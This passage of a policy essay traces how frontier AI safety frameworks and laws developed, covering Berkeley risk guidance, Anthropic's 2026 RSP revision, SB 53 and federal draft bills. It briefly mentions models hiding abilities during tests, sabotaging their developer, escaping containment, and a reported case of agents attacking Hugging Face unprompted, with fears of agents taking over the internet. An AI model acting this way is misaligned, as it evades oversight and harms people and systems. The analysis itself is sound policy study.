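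Four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to fill the gap on catastrophic risks with *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022). They drafted text that NIST could use because they assumed the agency lacked the staff to write it. They first posted the paper in June 2022, more than a year before the RSP, and revised it in February 2023. They wanted developers to look for likely misuses, rate possible harms on a scale that included harm to society as a whole, and report incidents in a standard format. For the most general models, they suggested that red teams interact with a system at length to find abilities its developer had not expected.

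They also described how such guidance might become law without any company going first. Courts and insurers could treat following it as evidence of reasonable care, and regulators sometimes make a voluntary standard compulsory for an industry. But they suggested basing guidance for general-purpose models partly on what DeepMind and OpenAI already did. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, for example, it listed ways people might misuse the model, and that list apparently influenced which uses the company later banned for GPT-3.

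The Berkeley group went on to write a fuller document for developers of general-purpose models. In *Future Proof?*, Barrett (2023) told a standards meeting on 10 October 2023, three weeks after Anthropic announced the RSP, that the group had already published two full drafts. More than 70 people had commented, and the group had tried the draft guidance on GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. The group must have started this work well before Anthropic's announcement.

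According to Barrett's slides, the draft told developers to set risk tolerances, test a model with red teams, and check whether it could help spread biological and other weapons. It also told them to add safeguards, such as independent audits and gradual increases in scale, and to report the risks to outsiders. They should then use all of this to decide whether to go ahead with each major stage of development or release.

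The current version, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), adds material on models that hide their abilities during tests and on protecting model weights. All eight authors listed Berkeley affiliations. In a Tech Policy Press article, *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*, the group asked governments to go further than any American state has gone by making such standards compulsory, with criteria for unacceptable risk and a regulator able to enforce them.

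### The papers that companies helped to write

Two influential papers from 2023 are harder to classify. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023), published in May, set out how developers should test for dangerous capabilities. Ten of its 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. The other eight included Paul Christiano, the main outside designer of the RSP, which came out four months later, and Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who later helped write the EU Code.

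The paper lists nine kinds of dangerous capability, including a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, deceive people, acquire weapons and copy itself to other machines. Under its proposal, developers would test weaker models for early warnings before a large training run, test at regular intervals during the run, and delay or pause training if the results were worrying enough. Shevlane and colleagues also proposed that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it fails to behave as intended. A model that could guide a novice through making a bioweapon would therefore count as highly dangerous even if it had always refused to do so in tests.

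*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) followed in July with a plan for governments. Three of the six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, though signing did not commit any author's employer to the proposals. The paper recommends that developers assess risks before release, let outside experts examine their models, and match their safeguards to the risk. Depending on the risk, the outcome could range from unrestricted release to no release. Regulators might also require companies to report serious accidents.

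Anderljung and colleagues called self-regulation an important first step but probably not enough. They discussed requiring licences to release the most dangerous models and perhaps to develop them. They cited as one precedent the Federal Select Agent Program, which requires people who hold certain dangerous organisms and toxins to register, assess their security and accept inspections. They could compare the risks of dangerous pathogens and stolen model weights without relying on a company's safety framework.

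The table traces five elements of the later rules to early sources. Older versions of some of them may well exist.

| Element | Early source without company authors | Early source with company authors |
|---|---|---|
| Published risk plan | NIST, January 2023, asks for transparent risk policies; SB 294, September 2023, asks frontier developers for plans | Anthropic's RSP, September 2023 |
| Capability thresholds | METR, September 2023 | Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023, as a rule of thumb |
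| Dangerous-capability tests | Barrett and colleagues, 2022, through red teams | Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023, in detail |
| Tiered safeguards | Biosafety levels, for laboratories; METR, September 2023, for AI | Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 |
| Incident reports | Barrett and colleagues, 2022, as voluntary guidance | Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023, in passing; Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023, as a possible legal duty |

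Non-developers produced the earlier sources for risk plans, tests and incident reports. Thresholds for AI first appeared in a paper that company staff wrote with others, including Christiano. The work of NIST and the Berkeley group lacks if-then commitments. Berkeley's decision points come fairly close, but its priority steps do not match particular safeguards to particular capabilities.

METR, which trains no frontier models, made that match. But it was not a typical outsider, since it had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic and included the man who had discussed the idea with Amodei. A university without such access might have taken longer to arrive at the same design, though probably by months rather than years, because so much of it was already in print.

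Anthropic's own additions were mostly working details, such as how much effort to put into bringing out a model's abilities before judging it safe. Outsiders would have found these harder to supply, but legislators did not need them, because the American statutes leave such details to each company.

### A regime without a company template

Officials wrote the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems without a safety framework to copy. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, two years before the first RSP. The proposal classified systems by how people use them, so software for screening job applicants, for instance, would face strict rules.

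The draft AI Act specified what providers had to address but was vague about how. As Barrett and colleagues described it in 2022, providers had to consider known and foreseeable risks, allow for foreseeable misuse, and tell users about any remaining risks. The detail was to come from harmonised standards, which the European Commission describes as translating legal requirements into technical specifications. A company that follows these standards can presume that it meets the Act's corresponding requirements. The Council of the European Union's *Complying with AI Act requirements* (2025) lists standards in preparation on trustworthiness, risk management, quality management and cybersecurity.

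The European standards have taken a very long time. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, set up a joint committee in June 2021. Adam Leon Smith, in *What happened*, predicted that nobody would adopt its standards before 2026. In October 2025 the two bodies were still preparing to open the quality management standard to comments. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced an exceptional measure to save time. A standard could skip its final vote if the enquiry stage went well, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version. Even so, several standards were later not due until April 2027, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, and the Commission began drafting guidelines in case they were late. The EU has since postponed the high-risk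 rules themselves.

By comparison, nine experts wrote the safety chapter of the EU Code in nine months, with several companies' frameworks to draw on. The frameworks may explain some of the difference. Smith mentions that parts of the Act had no counterpart in existing international standards, so the committee had no template for them. But he also blames the complexity of the work, a shortage of resources, and the need for agreement within one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. The Code's nine experts had fewer kinds of company to write for and could settle the text among themselves. NIST's 18 months also suggest that a public body can write guidance fairly quickly if it is general and voluntary.

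The high-risk rules did have an important gap. As Shevlane and colleagues pointed out, a model with dangerous enough capabilities can do harm even in a setting that looks low-risk. A chatbot for biology homework is not obviously a high-risk use, but the same model might help someone culture a pathogen. Rules based on use would cover the homework help but not the model's other capabilities.

People who don't build frontier models also saw the problem. In 2022 Barrett and colleagues wrote that the draft Act seemed highly focused on end uses, and asked for separate guidance on general-purpose models. They also quoted a 2021 compromise text in which EU negotiators had already tried to define general-purpose AI. Officials therefore knew about the gap before ChatGPT existed, but took longer to decide what to do about it.

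### What a company can prove

Karnofsky thinks policymakers find it easier to require what companies already do, based on his own discussions with them. The officials he met cared a great deal about whether a safety measure was feasible without unduly slowing the industry. He thinks this describes the current political climate and may not last.

Karnofsky works at Anthropic, whose strategy depends on this claim being true, but he has also spent years trying to persuade companies and governments. There are exceptions to the claim. The EU Code asks for a separate risk executive, which almost no company had described, and Illinois requires yearly outside audits. Other industries already know what these procedures cost. Officials have been slower to require technical safeguards that might be very expensive.

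Uncertainty about the cost of complying can affect whether officials adopt a rule. Suppose a rule making companies block dangerous biology questions would bring society a benefit worth 10, and officials think complying is equally likely to cost 4 or 20. The expected cost is 12, so they reject the rule.

An outside researcher then publishes a report arguing that the safeguard is cheap. Officials find the report reasonable but wonder whether the researcher understands commercial products, so they raise their probability that the safeguard is cheap only to 0.6. If a company installs the safeguard and stays in business, they raise it to 0.9.

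| What officials have seen | Chance that the cost is 4 | Expected cost | Decision on a rule worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new evidence | 0.5 | 12 | Reject |
| An outsider's report | 0.6 | 10.4 | Reject |
| A company that complies | 0.9 | 5.6 | Adopt |

If p is the chance of the low cost, the expected cost is 4p + 20(1 − p), or 20 − 16p. Officials adopt the rule once p is above 0.625. The outsider's report moved the odds of a low cost from 1:1 to 3:2, which put p just short of that, at 0.6. A second, independent report of equal strength would have been enough, because it would move the odds to 9:4, raising p to about 0.69 and lowering the expected cost to about 8.9. So a company's example is quicker and more convincing, but several good outside studies might also persuade officials.

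### Why a company might exceed the rules

The company in the example needs a reason to pay for a safeguard before anyone requires it. *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) offers one unrelated to conscience. In its model, two firms in an industry can each use either a dirty technology or a cleaner, more expensive one. The firms know how expensive the cleaner technology is, but the government does not. One firm can use the cleaner technology more cheaply than the other.

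The game has two periods. In the first, there is no rule, and the more efficient firm decides whether to adopt the clean technology anyway and lose some profit. The government sees what the firm does and revises its estimate of the technology's cost. In the second period, the government decides whether to make everyone use the technology. If it does, the efficient firm's costs go up but its rival's go up by more, so the firm can end up better off than before, which gives it a reason to accept the early loss.

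Telling the government that the technology is cheap would not work, because the firm gains from the rule whatever the true cost and would say the same thing either way. Adopting the technology is more convincing because the firm sacrifices more when the cost is high. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's endorsement of a bill is much weaker evidence of costs than its own use of a safeguard.

Denicolò finds that the signal works only under certain conditions:

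- The efficient firm profits from the rule despite its own higher costs.
- The rule is worth having if the cost is low and not if it is high.
- The government would not adopt the rule on what it already believes.
- Later profits matter enough to repay the early loss.

The invented rule fits the middle two, since its value of 10 lies between 4 and 20 and the starting chance of 0.5 is below 0.625.

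If the firm cares little about later profits, it never complies early. If it cares moderately, it complies early only when the cost is low, so the government learns the true cost. If it cares a great deal, it may also comply early when the cost is high, because it can still gain from a rule that burdens its rival. The government can then adopt a rule that costs more than it is worth. In one of Denicolò's numerical examples, this bluff becomes possible when the second period counts for more than 1.65 times as much as the first.

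The same thing can happen in the invented example. Suppose the company always installs the safeguard when the cost is 4 and does so 60% of the time when the cost is 20. Its compliance then raises the chance that the cost is low only to 0.625, which gives officials no reason to prefer the rule. AI developers are spending huge sums now for profits they expect later, so officials have some reason to worry about bluffing.

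Denicolò's real cases come from the oil and chemical industries. In 1992 California introduced stricter petrol standards, which the industry association strongly opposed but Arco, the largest firm, supported. Arco had developed a cleaner petrol in the 1980s and asked the regulator to base later standards on it. The industry became more concentrated afterwards, which suggests that Arco may have gained at its rivals' expense. DuPont, which held patents on substitutes for the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, left an industry alliance in the mid-1980s and lobbied for tighter rules on those chemicals. It gained substantial market power when the tighter rules came in.

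### How well the signal fits AI

Arco and DuPont did not have to be safety-focused companies to send the signal. Any AI developer that could use a safeguard cheaply and expected to benefit from a rule could send the same signal, including Google or Microsoft. This weakens the argument for building frontier models to influence the law, since other companies would have built them even if Anthropic had not.

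Anthropic's supporters can fairly reply that a purely commercial firm will be the first to adopt a safety policy only if it expects a rule and thinks the rule will hurt its rivals. When regulation looks unlikely, perhaps no such firm will volunteer. A company that values safety for its own sake might still adopt a policy, which would give officials at least one example to study.

However, Anthropic's good intentions make its example less informative. Officials learn little about a safeguard's cost from a company that would have adopted it even if it were very expensive. Anthropic does weigh cost, and its ability to keep competing after adding a safeguard is some evidence that the cost is manageable. But officials would learn more from a rival that cared less about safety and adopted the safeguard anyway.

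Non-developers also need to know whether one company's costs resemble another's. In Denicolò's model, the two firms' costs rise and fall together, and the government knows the gap between the two costs. AI developers vary more. A company that runs its model on its own computers can check every question and answer, but if it lets anyone download the weights, users can run the model without those checks. A filter that is cheap for Anthropic may therefore be useless for Meta's downloadable models, where a similar level of protection could mean not releasing the weights.

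Companies may also exaggerate the cost of a rule they dislike. In Denicolò's model, the less efficient firm has no credible way to show that the cost is high, so the government ignores it. Real officials may find it difficult to ignore such a firm if nobody outside the industry knows the true cost. Anthropic says it cannot meet higher safeguards alone, and the part of its claim about the security of model weights is more believable because RAND, a non-developer, reached a similar conclusion.

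Officials can also draw conclusions from a company's failure to adopt a safeguard. Suppose a company adopts it with probability 0.9 when the cost is 4 and 0.1 when the cost is 20. If officials see that the company has not adopted it, they should lower the probability of the low cost from 0.5 to 0.1, which raises the expected cost from 12 to 18.4. A government that relies on company practice to judge what is feasible will therefore tend to think that untried safeguards are too expensive. This is one way company practice could become the upper limit on legal requirements, as critics fear, rather than the minimum Karnofsky hoped for.

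*A Rent-Seeking Model of Voluntary Overcompliance* offers a less favourable explanation of the same behaviour. In the model, a polluting firm makes a small concession before a lobbying contest with an environmental group. The group then has less to gain from winning, so it lobbies less hard. Society is better off than with no concession, but the firm concedes less than would be best for society. Critics of SB 53 could argue that companies' safety frameworks similarly made the need for a strict law seem less urgent.

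Denicolò suggests a way to tell the explanations apart. A firm that wants to prevent regulation would prefer that no tougher rule passed, while a firm that is signalling may welcome one and lobby for it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which fits the signalling explanation better. But a firm might support a mild law because it expects a stricter one otherwise. Its position on bills that would cost it a lot is therefore better evidence than its support for a law that mostly formalised what it already did.

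### What the ASL-3 safeguards showed

Anthropic's activation of its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 is the best real case of a developer proving that a demanding measure is practical. Nine months later, Anthropic wrote that the standard "did prove feasible" and that it had met it alone, at "reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but it gave no figure. Officials making the calculation in the invented example would want to know how much computing power the safeguards' classifiers use, how often they block legitimate biologists, and how much business the company has lost.

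Even without a figure, the case provides evidence that would have been hard to get in a university. According to Karnofsky, besides developing the classifiers, Anthropic had to build them into its products, keep updating them, decide which customers to exempt, and make sure that partners selling its models applied the same rules. An academic team could build a classifier for a downloadable model and measure how many attacks it stopped, but could not easily find out whether paying customers would tolerate it.

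Anthropic also reports that some other companies have introduced similar classifiers. If so, the evidence is considerably stronger, because one company's safeguard might reflect its unusual values or finances. That explanation becomes less likely each time a competitor with different priorities adopts a similar one.

The evidence is weaker for the other half of ASL-3, which concerns the theft of model weights. Karnofsky recalls that people disagreed about whether the standard covered theft by skilled employees with authorised access. He thinks stopping such employees was unrealistic in the time available. If the standard excluded them, he thinks Anthropic probably met it even without one of its main new measures, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. Anyone citing ASL-3 as proof that strong security is practical would have to say which interpretation they mean.

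Few officials seem to have used Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 as proof of feasibility. The *California Report*, published a month later, mentioned it as a sign that AI was becoming more dangerous. SB 53 followed in September and requires developers only to describe how they apply safeguards. The EU Code does require safeguards that withstand deliberate attack, but its drafters were about seven months into their nine months of work when Anthropic activated ASL-3, so the activation could have influenced them only late in the process.

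The American laws mostly require developers to publish plans and report incidents. Nobody seriously doubted that a company with revenues above $500 million could afford this, so a developer's example did little to show that compliance was feasible. The example still had some political value, since the California legislature cited industry practice in its findings. A developer's example would be most useful for showing that companies could comply with a rule requiring specific protection against bioweapons misuse, but California, New York and Illinois have not passed one.

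## What the leading developer did to the norm in 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the best-known promise in its RSP, which was to pause the development or release of a model if it could not first put the required safeguards in place. No American statute required such a pause, so American law did not replace the promise. Later that year, as Congress considered stricter rules, Anthropic also had to decide how strict a law it would accept.

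### What version 3.0 changed

Under its old Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised safeguards for each level of dangerous ability, whatever other companies did. Version 3.0, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), instead lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals separately from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic no longer promises to take the industry-wide measures alone.

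| What a model could do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert-backed teams make weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's Level 4 |
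| Sabotage the company that relies on it, for example by tampering with its successor's training | Report on the model's abilities, the monitoring and the risk | Make a strong argument that the model will not do this |
| Dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Run ambitious security projects, keep records of all critical AI development, and test the model's alignment | Show that even leading states and malicious insiders could not use the model to cause a catastrophe |

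METR's bioweapons example belongs in the first row, where Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and expects to meet its own recommendation to the industry. The two lists differ further down. Anthropic now recommends RAND's security Level 4, which is meant to stop states from stealing model weights, but does not promise to reach it.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI assessment by Williams and Freund, finds that Anthropic weakened its promises about future safeguards but none of the safeguards it already had. It also notes some smaller cuts. The old policy required Anthropic to write a case for safety once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The new policy drops that threshold, and the remaining one for AI research is a model that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The new policy also no longer covers radiological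 and nuclear risks, and does not explain why.

The promise to pause had always been conditional. The first RSP had an exception for extreme emergencies, and the second widened it so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. But strict safeguards were the default under both versions. Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and needs a reason to strengthen them.

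An appendix describes what Anthropic will do in three situations. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as safe as they are. If one rival introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but it won't necessarily delay anything.

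The last of these is a written commitment to a small race to the top, with Anthropic as the follower. Williams and Freund welcome it and hope other companies will adopt it. The two promises to delay are harder to rely on, because Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to know whether the conditions hold. Companies keep their unreleased models and security arrangements secret, so strong evidence about every competitor will be rare.

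### The roadmap and the risk reports

Anthropic replaced the old promise with two kinds of document. One of them, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One early goal was to develop a method of attacking Anthropic's own safeguards that works better than the combined efforts of the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws. Another was to propose a "regulatory ladder", a set of rules that would become stricter as risks increased. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic says it will publicly grade its progress.

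Risk Reports come out every three to six months and cover all of the company's public models, as well as unreleased ones that could add significant risk. Each report has to describe the dangers, the evidence and the safeguards, estimate the risk that remains, and explain why the benefits justify it. Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier developer that explained its decisions in such a structured way.

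The reports also show how much Anthropic has changed its treatment of rivals' models. In 2023 it ignored them when judging danger, but it may now justify going ahead partly by arguing that other developers' models already impose similar risks. If that argument plays a major role, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, and Anthropic must describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. It also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms.

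Anthropic could therefore publish a report that calls a model dangerous and release the model anyway. Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would cause as much alarm as a pause. They also object that Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The policy requires a full outside review only if a model is highly capable and the public report omits information an outside researcher would need to assess the risk. In practice Anthropic has done more than the policy requires, and METR reviewed several of the reports within the first year.

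### The defence of the change

Anthropic rewrote its policy mainly because the thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could reach the highest safeguards alone. It considered defining ASL-4 so that compliance would be easy, but thought this would undermine the policy's intent. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

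Karnofsky led the work on the new version and had pushed for it for about a year. He reports that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers by then without stopping development, perhaps for years, or slowing it to a similar extent. The staff preparing for ASL-4 could either try very ambitious projects that would probably fail, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirements would not apply soon.

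Karnofsky also thought the old rule made it harder to assess risk honestly. If Anthropic concluded that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, it would have to pause, at great cost and with little obvious benefit to the public. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were still below the threshold. He does not believe the company made any unreasonable judgements, but he expects staff to write more candidly when a finding does not automatically require a pause.

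This is a serious problem for any if-then commitment that a company enforces against itself, because the larger the penalty for crossing a threshold, the more reason the company has to find that it hasn't. One remedy is to remove the penalty, as Anthropic did. Another is to keep the promise but give up control over it by letting someone else decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

Karnofsky thinks that a pause by one company would probably fail as a warning because the evidence would be too unclear to persuade others. If Anthropic paused, he thinks it would look alarmist, and its rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. This seems to conflict with Amodei's account, in which responsible practices help Anthropic recruit and so put pressure on its rivals. Both could be right if the pressure works only for practices that do not slow a company down much. Karnofsky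 now hopes that companies will adopt more and more safeguards that are compatible with speed, and that regulators will gradually make them compulsory.

Williams and Freund reacted badly to the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic could keep its promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They think the competition problem is real, but they argue that if only collective action can keep the risk low, Anthropic should push much harder for strong regulation, a conclusion it had not fully accepted.

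### What the critics said

Many critics cared less about whether the new policy was sensible than about what Anthropic had let people believe about the old one. In the online discussion of Karnofsky's defence, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. Another said people had made career decisions because of the promise to pause. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise, but he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom.

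His earlier writing is consistent on this, since he and METR had described exceptions for competition from the start. But an exception in a footnote is easy to miss, and Anthropic benefited from the stronger reading when it recruited staff and presented the RSP to governments. The critics have the stronger argument, because a company that wants credit for a conditional promise should state the condition as prominently as the promise.

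Other objections concerned the effect on the industry. One commenter thought at least one company should have to show that its risks were low in absolute terms, because otherwise releasing a model without such proof would become standard practice. Another questioned the distinction between cautious and incautious developers, since a cautious developer that matches its rivals' speed may no longer be cautious. Others complained that Anthropic had buried the most important lesson, that society cannot leave AI safety to the companies. Karnofsky agreed with the lesson and hoped regulators would draw it from the new policy.

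Hubinger, who had defended RSPs in 2023 as "pauses done right", made the most significant concession. He said the case for RSPs had always depended heavily on them becoming regulation, which was now extremely unlikely, so people should give that case less weight. He thought the new RSP relied on transparency instead. He did not accept that his earlier description of the policy was wrong, because the text did say when Anthropic would pause, even though the company could change it.

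"Extremely unlikely" already looks too strong. Illinois passed its audit requirement a few months later, and in November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. According to Stanton, voters had shown they were unhappy about AI, and Democratic leaders have joined calls for a federal bill. But the concession is correct that the voluntary promise to pause ended before any American legislature had made it compulsory. Supporters took that risk when they chose to begin with companies.

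### Whether rivals loosened or copied

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, without adding anything like the Risk Reports. They believe many companies modelled their frameworks on the RSP, in which case a retreat by Anthropic could spread the same way. This was a prediction, and they gave no example of a company that had done it.

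By the summer, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had found that four of the leading companies had weakened their promises to pause. Anthropic was presumably one of them. The finding fits the prediction, but it does not establish that the other three were following Anthropic. SaferAI had reported in 2025, before the new RSP, that several companies were judging their risks relative to their competitors'. Other companies may therefore have begun weakening their commitments before Anthropic did, and all four were under similar commercial pressure.

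Rivals have also shown little sign so far of copying the new documents. The frameworks survived, and the duty to have one no longer depends on Anthropic's example, because California and the EU now require or expect it. The promise to pause had no such support in American law, and several companies weakened theirs in the same period.

### What SB 53 does when a company weakens its framework

SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic rewrote the RSP, and it did not prevent the change. The statute lets a large developer change its framework as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the justification, and the new framework may be weaker than the old one.

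Suppose a company promises in its legal framework to withhold any model able to help with a bioweapon until the weights are safe from theft. Releasing such a model without that protection would break the law. But the company could first replace the promise with a statement that it will "consider" the security of the weights before release. Once the new version takes effect, the Attorney General can enforce only the weaker statement.

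The company would still have to cover the statute's ten topics, follow the current version of its framework, and keep reporting on its models and incidents, but none of these duties would require it to pause. The ban on materially false or misleading statements could matter more for Anthropic's new approach, because the company now relies on public accounts of its own risks. A Risk Report that seriously misdescribed a model's safeguards might break the law, even though the RSP that requires the report is voluntary.

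Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal requirements, so a change to the RSP does not necessarily change what California can enforce against the company. The framework is the first place to look for what Anthropic is legally bound to do.

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic argued that it would stop companies from quietly abandoning their safety commitments, but the law does not stop them from doing so openly. When Anthropic changed its RSP, it announced the change, published the differences and explained its reasons at length, which is about all that SB 53 would have required if the RSP had been Anthropic's legal framework under the law.

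California law is now stricter than Anthropic's policy on one point. SB 53 still rules out the excuse that a rival's model gives the same dangerous information, while Anthropic has since loosened its policy to allow more weight for rivals' models.

The EU Code also gives the promise to pause some protection if Anthropic changes its mind. When Karnofsky wrote that governments had not come close to requiring a pause, a commenter pointed to Measure 4.2, under which signatories proceed only if they judge a model's systemic risks acceptable. Anthropic has signed the Code and did not withdraw when it changed the RSP. The company still defines what is acceptable, but the EU can ask it to justify a decision to go ahead.

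### How strict a law Anthropic has wanted

Anthropic's lobbying on SB 1047 in 2024 was the first important test of its support for strict rules. In July it told California's legislators that it would support the bill only if they amended it. It did not want the state to enforce safety standards before any harm had occurred, and preferred to hold companies responsible for a catastrophe if their safety plans had been inadequate. The legislators made some of the changes, and in August Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Anthropic had helped to weaken the bill and did not fully endorse it, but it gave the bill more support than most of the industry did.

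In June 2026, Anthropic asked for much stricter rules than SB 53, which it had endorsed in 2025. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports on an essay in which Amodei wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and require tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and the automation of research and development. He added that even more aggressive rules might become necessary, and complained that politics moves far too slowly for AI.

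Days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Amodei had called for a power to block dangerous models, and his company became the first to face something like it, but without the formal procedure he had wanted. The episode probably influenced the bill Anthropic drafted next.

### The leaked draft and the FRONTIER Act

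In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Hashim thought Anthropic's draft was much weaker, and many advocates of AI safety agreed.

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill would both require outside evaluators to assess companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act regulates who may do this work, but Anthropic's draft has no standards or licences for evaluators, so they could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects that evaluators would then compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Other industries in which companies pay for their own inspections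 face the same risk. Illinois partly addresses it by banning financial ties between the auditor and the developer.

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would need a federal court order to stop a dangerous model. The department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings, and the court would not defer to either the department or the evaluator. The court would also have to consider how the order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

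Both bills would preempt state laws on frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois, while leaving child safety laws in place. Anthropic's draft would go further by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model.

The draft also gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Congress would have to pass another law whenever the rules needed tightening, and states could no longer act in the meantime. ARI had warned about this combination when it criticised SB 53 as a model for federal law. The combination is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's goal from February, a ladder of rules that become stricter as risk increases.

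Hashim praised some provisions, such as those on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. A federal law requiring outside evaluation would also apply to companies that no state audit law covers. But he thought the draft put Anthropic's business interests ahead of its safety concerns, and he blamed the government's recent treatment of the company for making it defensive.

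### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the criticism within days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes much of the reply and disputes it point by point. Cimino said the draft, which Anthropic had shared with a small number of congressional offices, put the June proposals into legal language. He said it did not include everything the company wanted, partly because some of the company's ideas were too new.

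Cimino said Anthropic had argued since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety laws only with a very strong federal standard. He accepted that the draft needed revision and said Anthropic would make clearer that states keep an important role in areas such as standards for evaluators and a company's ability to shut down a model. He also pointed out that some members of Congress would not support a bill that did nothing to limit regulation.

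He compared the proposed procedure for blocking models to the way courts handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial, so the law should guard against its abuse. Mowshowitz replied that AI could cause irreversible harm, so the government should be able to block a model first and argue about it afterwards. He also noted that the evaluator, whom the company would choose, might be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

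Both have a point. A government that can remove any model without giving reasons can use that power to punish a company it dislikes, and Anthropic had recent cause to worry about this. But a quick court review after a temporary block could limit abuse without leaving a dangerous model available during the hearing. Mowshowitz suggested a formal procedure of this kind.

Cimino's answer on risk thresholds reveals the most about the race to the top. Critics thought the draft defined a catastrophe too narrowly. He replied that Anthropic had taken the threshold directly from California law, and agreed that it was probably time to revisit it. The threshold in SB 53 was a compromise reached in one state in 2025, and a year later Anthropic had offered it to Congress as a national standard. Critics had expected a minimum standard to become the maximum in this way, though this time they noticed early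 enough to object.

On 30 November, Amodei published an outline of a stronger law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and slower progress at the frontier. The last two go well beyond SB 53. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

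The timing of the November proposals allows more than one explanation. Amodei had called for a slower pace in September, before the draft leaked, so the proposals were not simply a response to criticism. But they also followed an election that made strict legislation more likely, and a company might want to influence a law it could no longer prevent. Because an outline commits Anthropic to less than a bill does, the revised draft will be better evidence of which rules the company will accept when they could delay its own models.

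Over the two years, Anthropic has asked for steadily more regulation in general terms but has tended to be more cautious about particular bills. It wanted a weaker SB 1047 than the legislators did, and its own federal draft gave the government less power than the FRONTIER Act. Its influence has usually moved the law from no rules towards some rules, and sometimes away from the strictest proposal available.

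### Embedded evaluators and the White House Accord

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He had become convinced that AI companies needed to slow down because AI was speeding up its own development and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He regarded the evaluators as key to any agreement on the pace of development because they could check whether companies were keeping to it.

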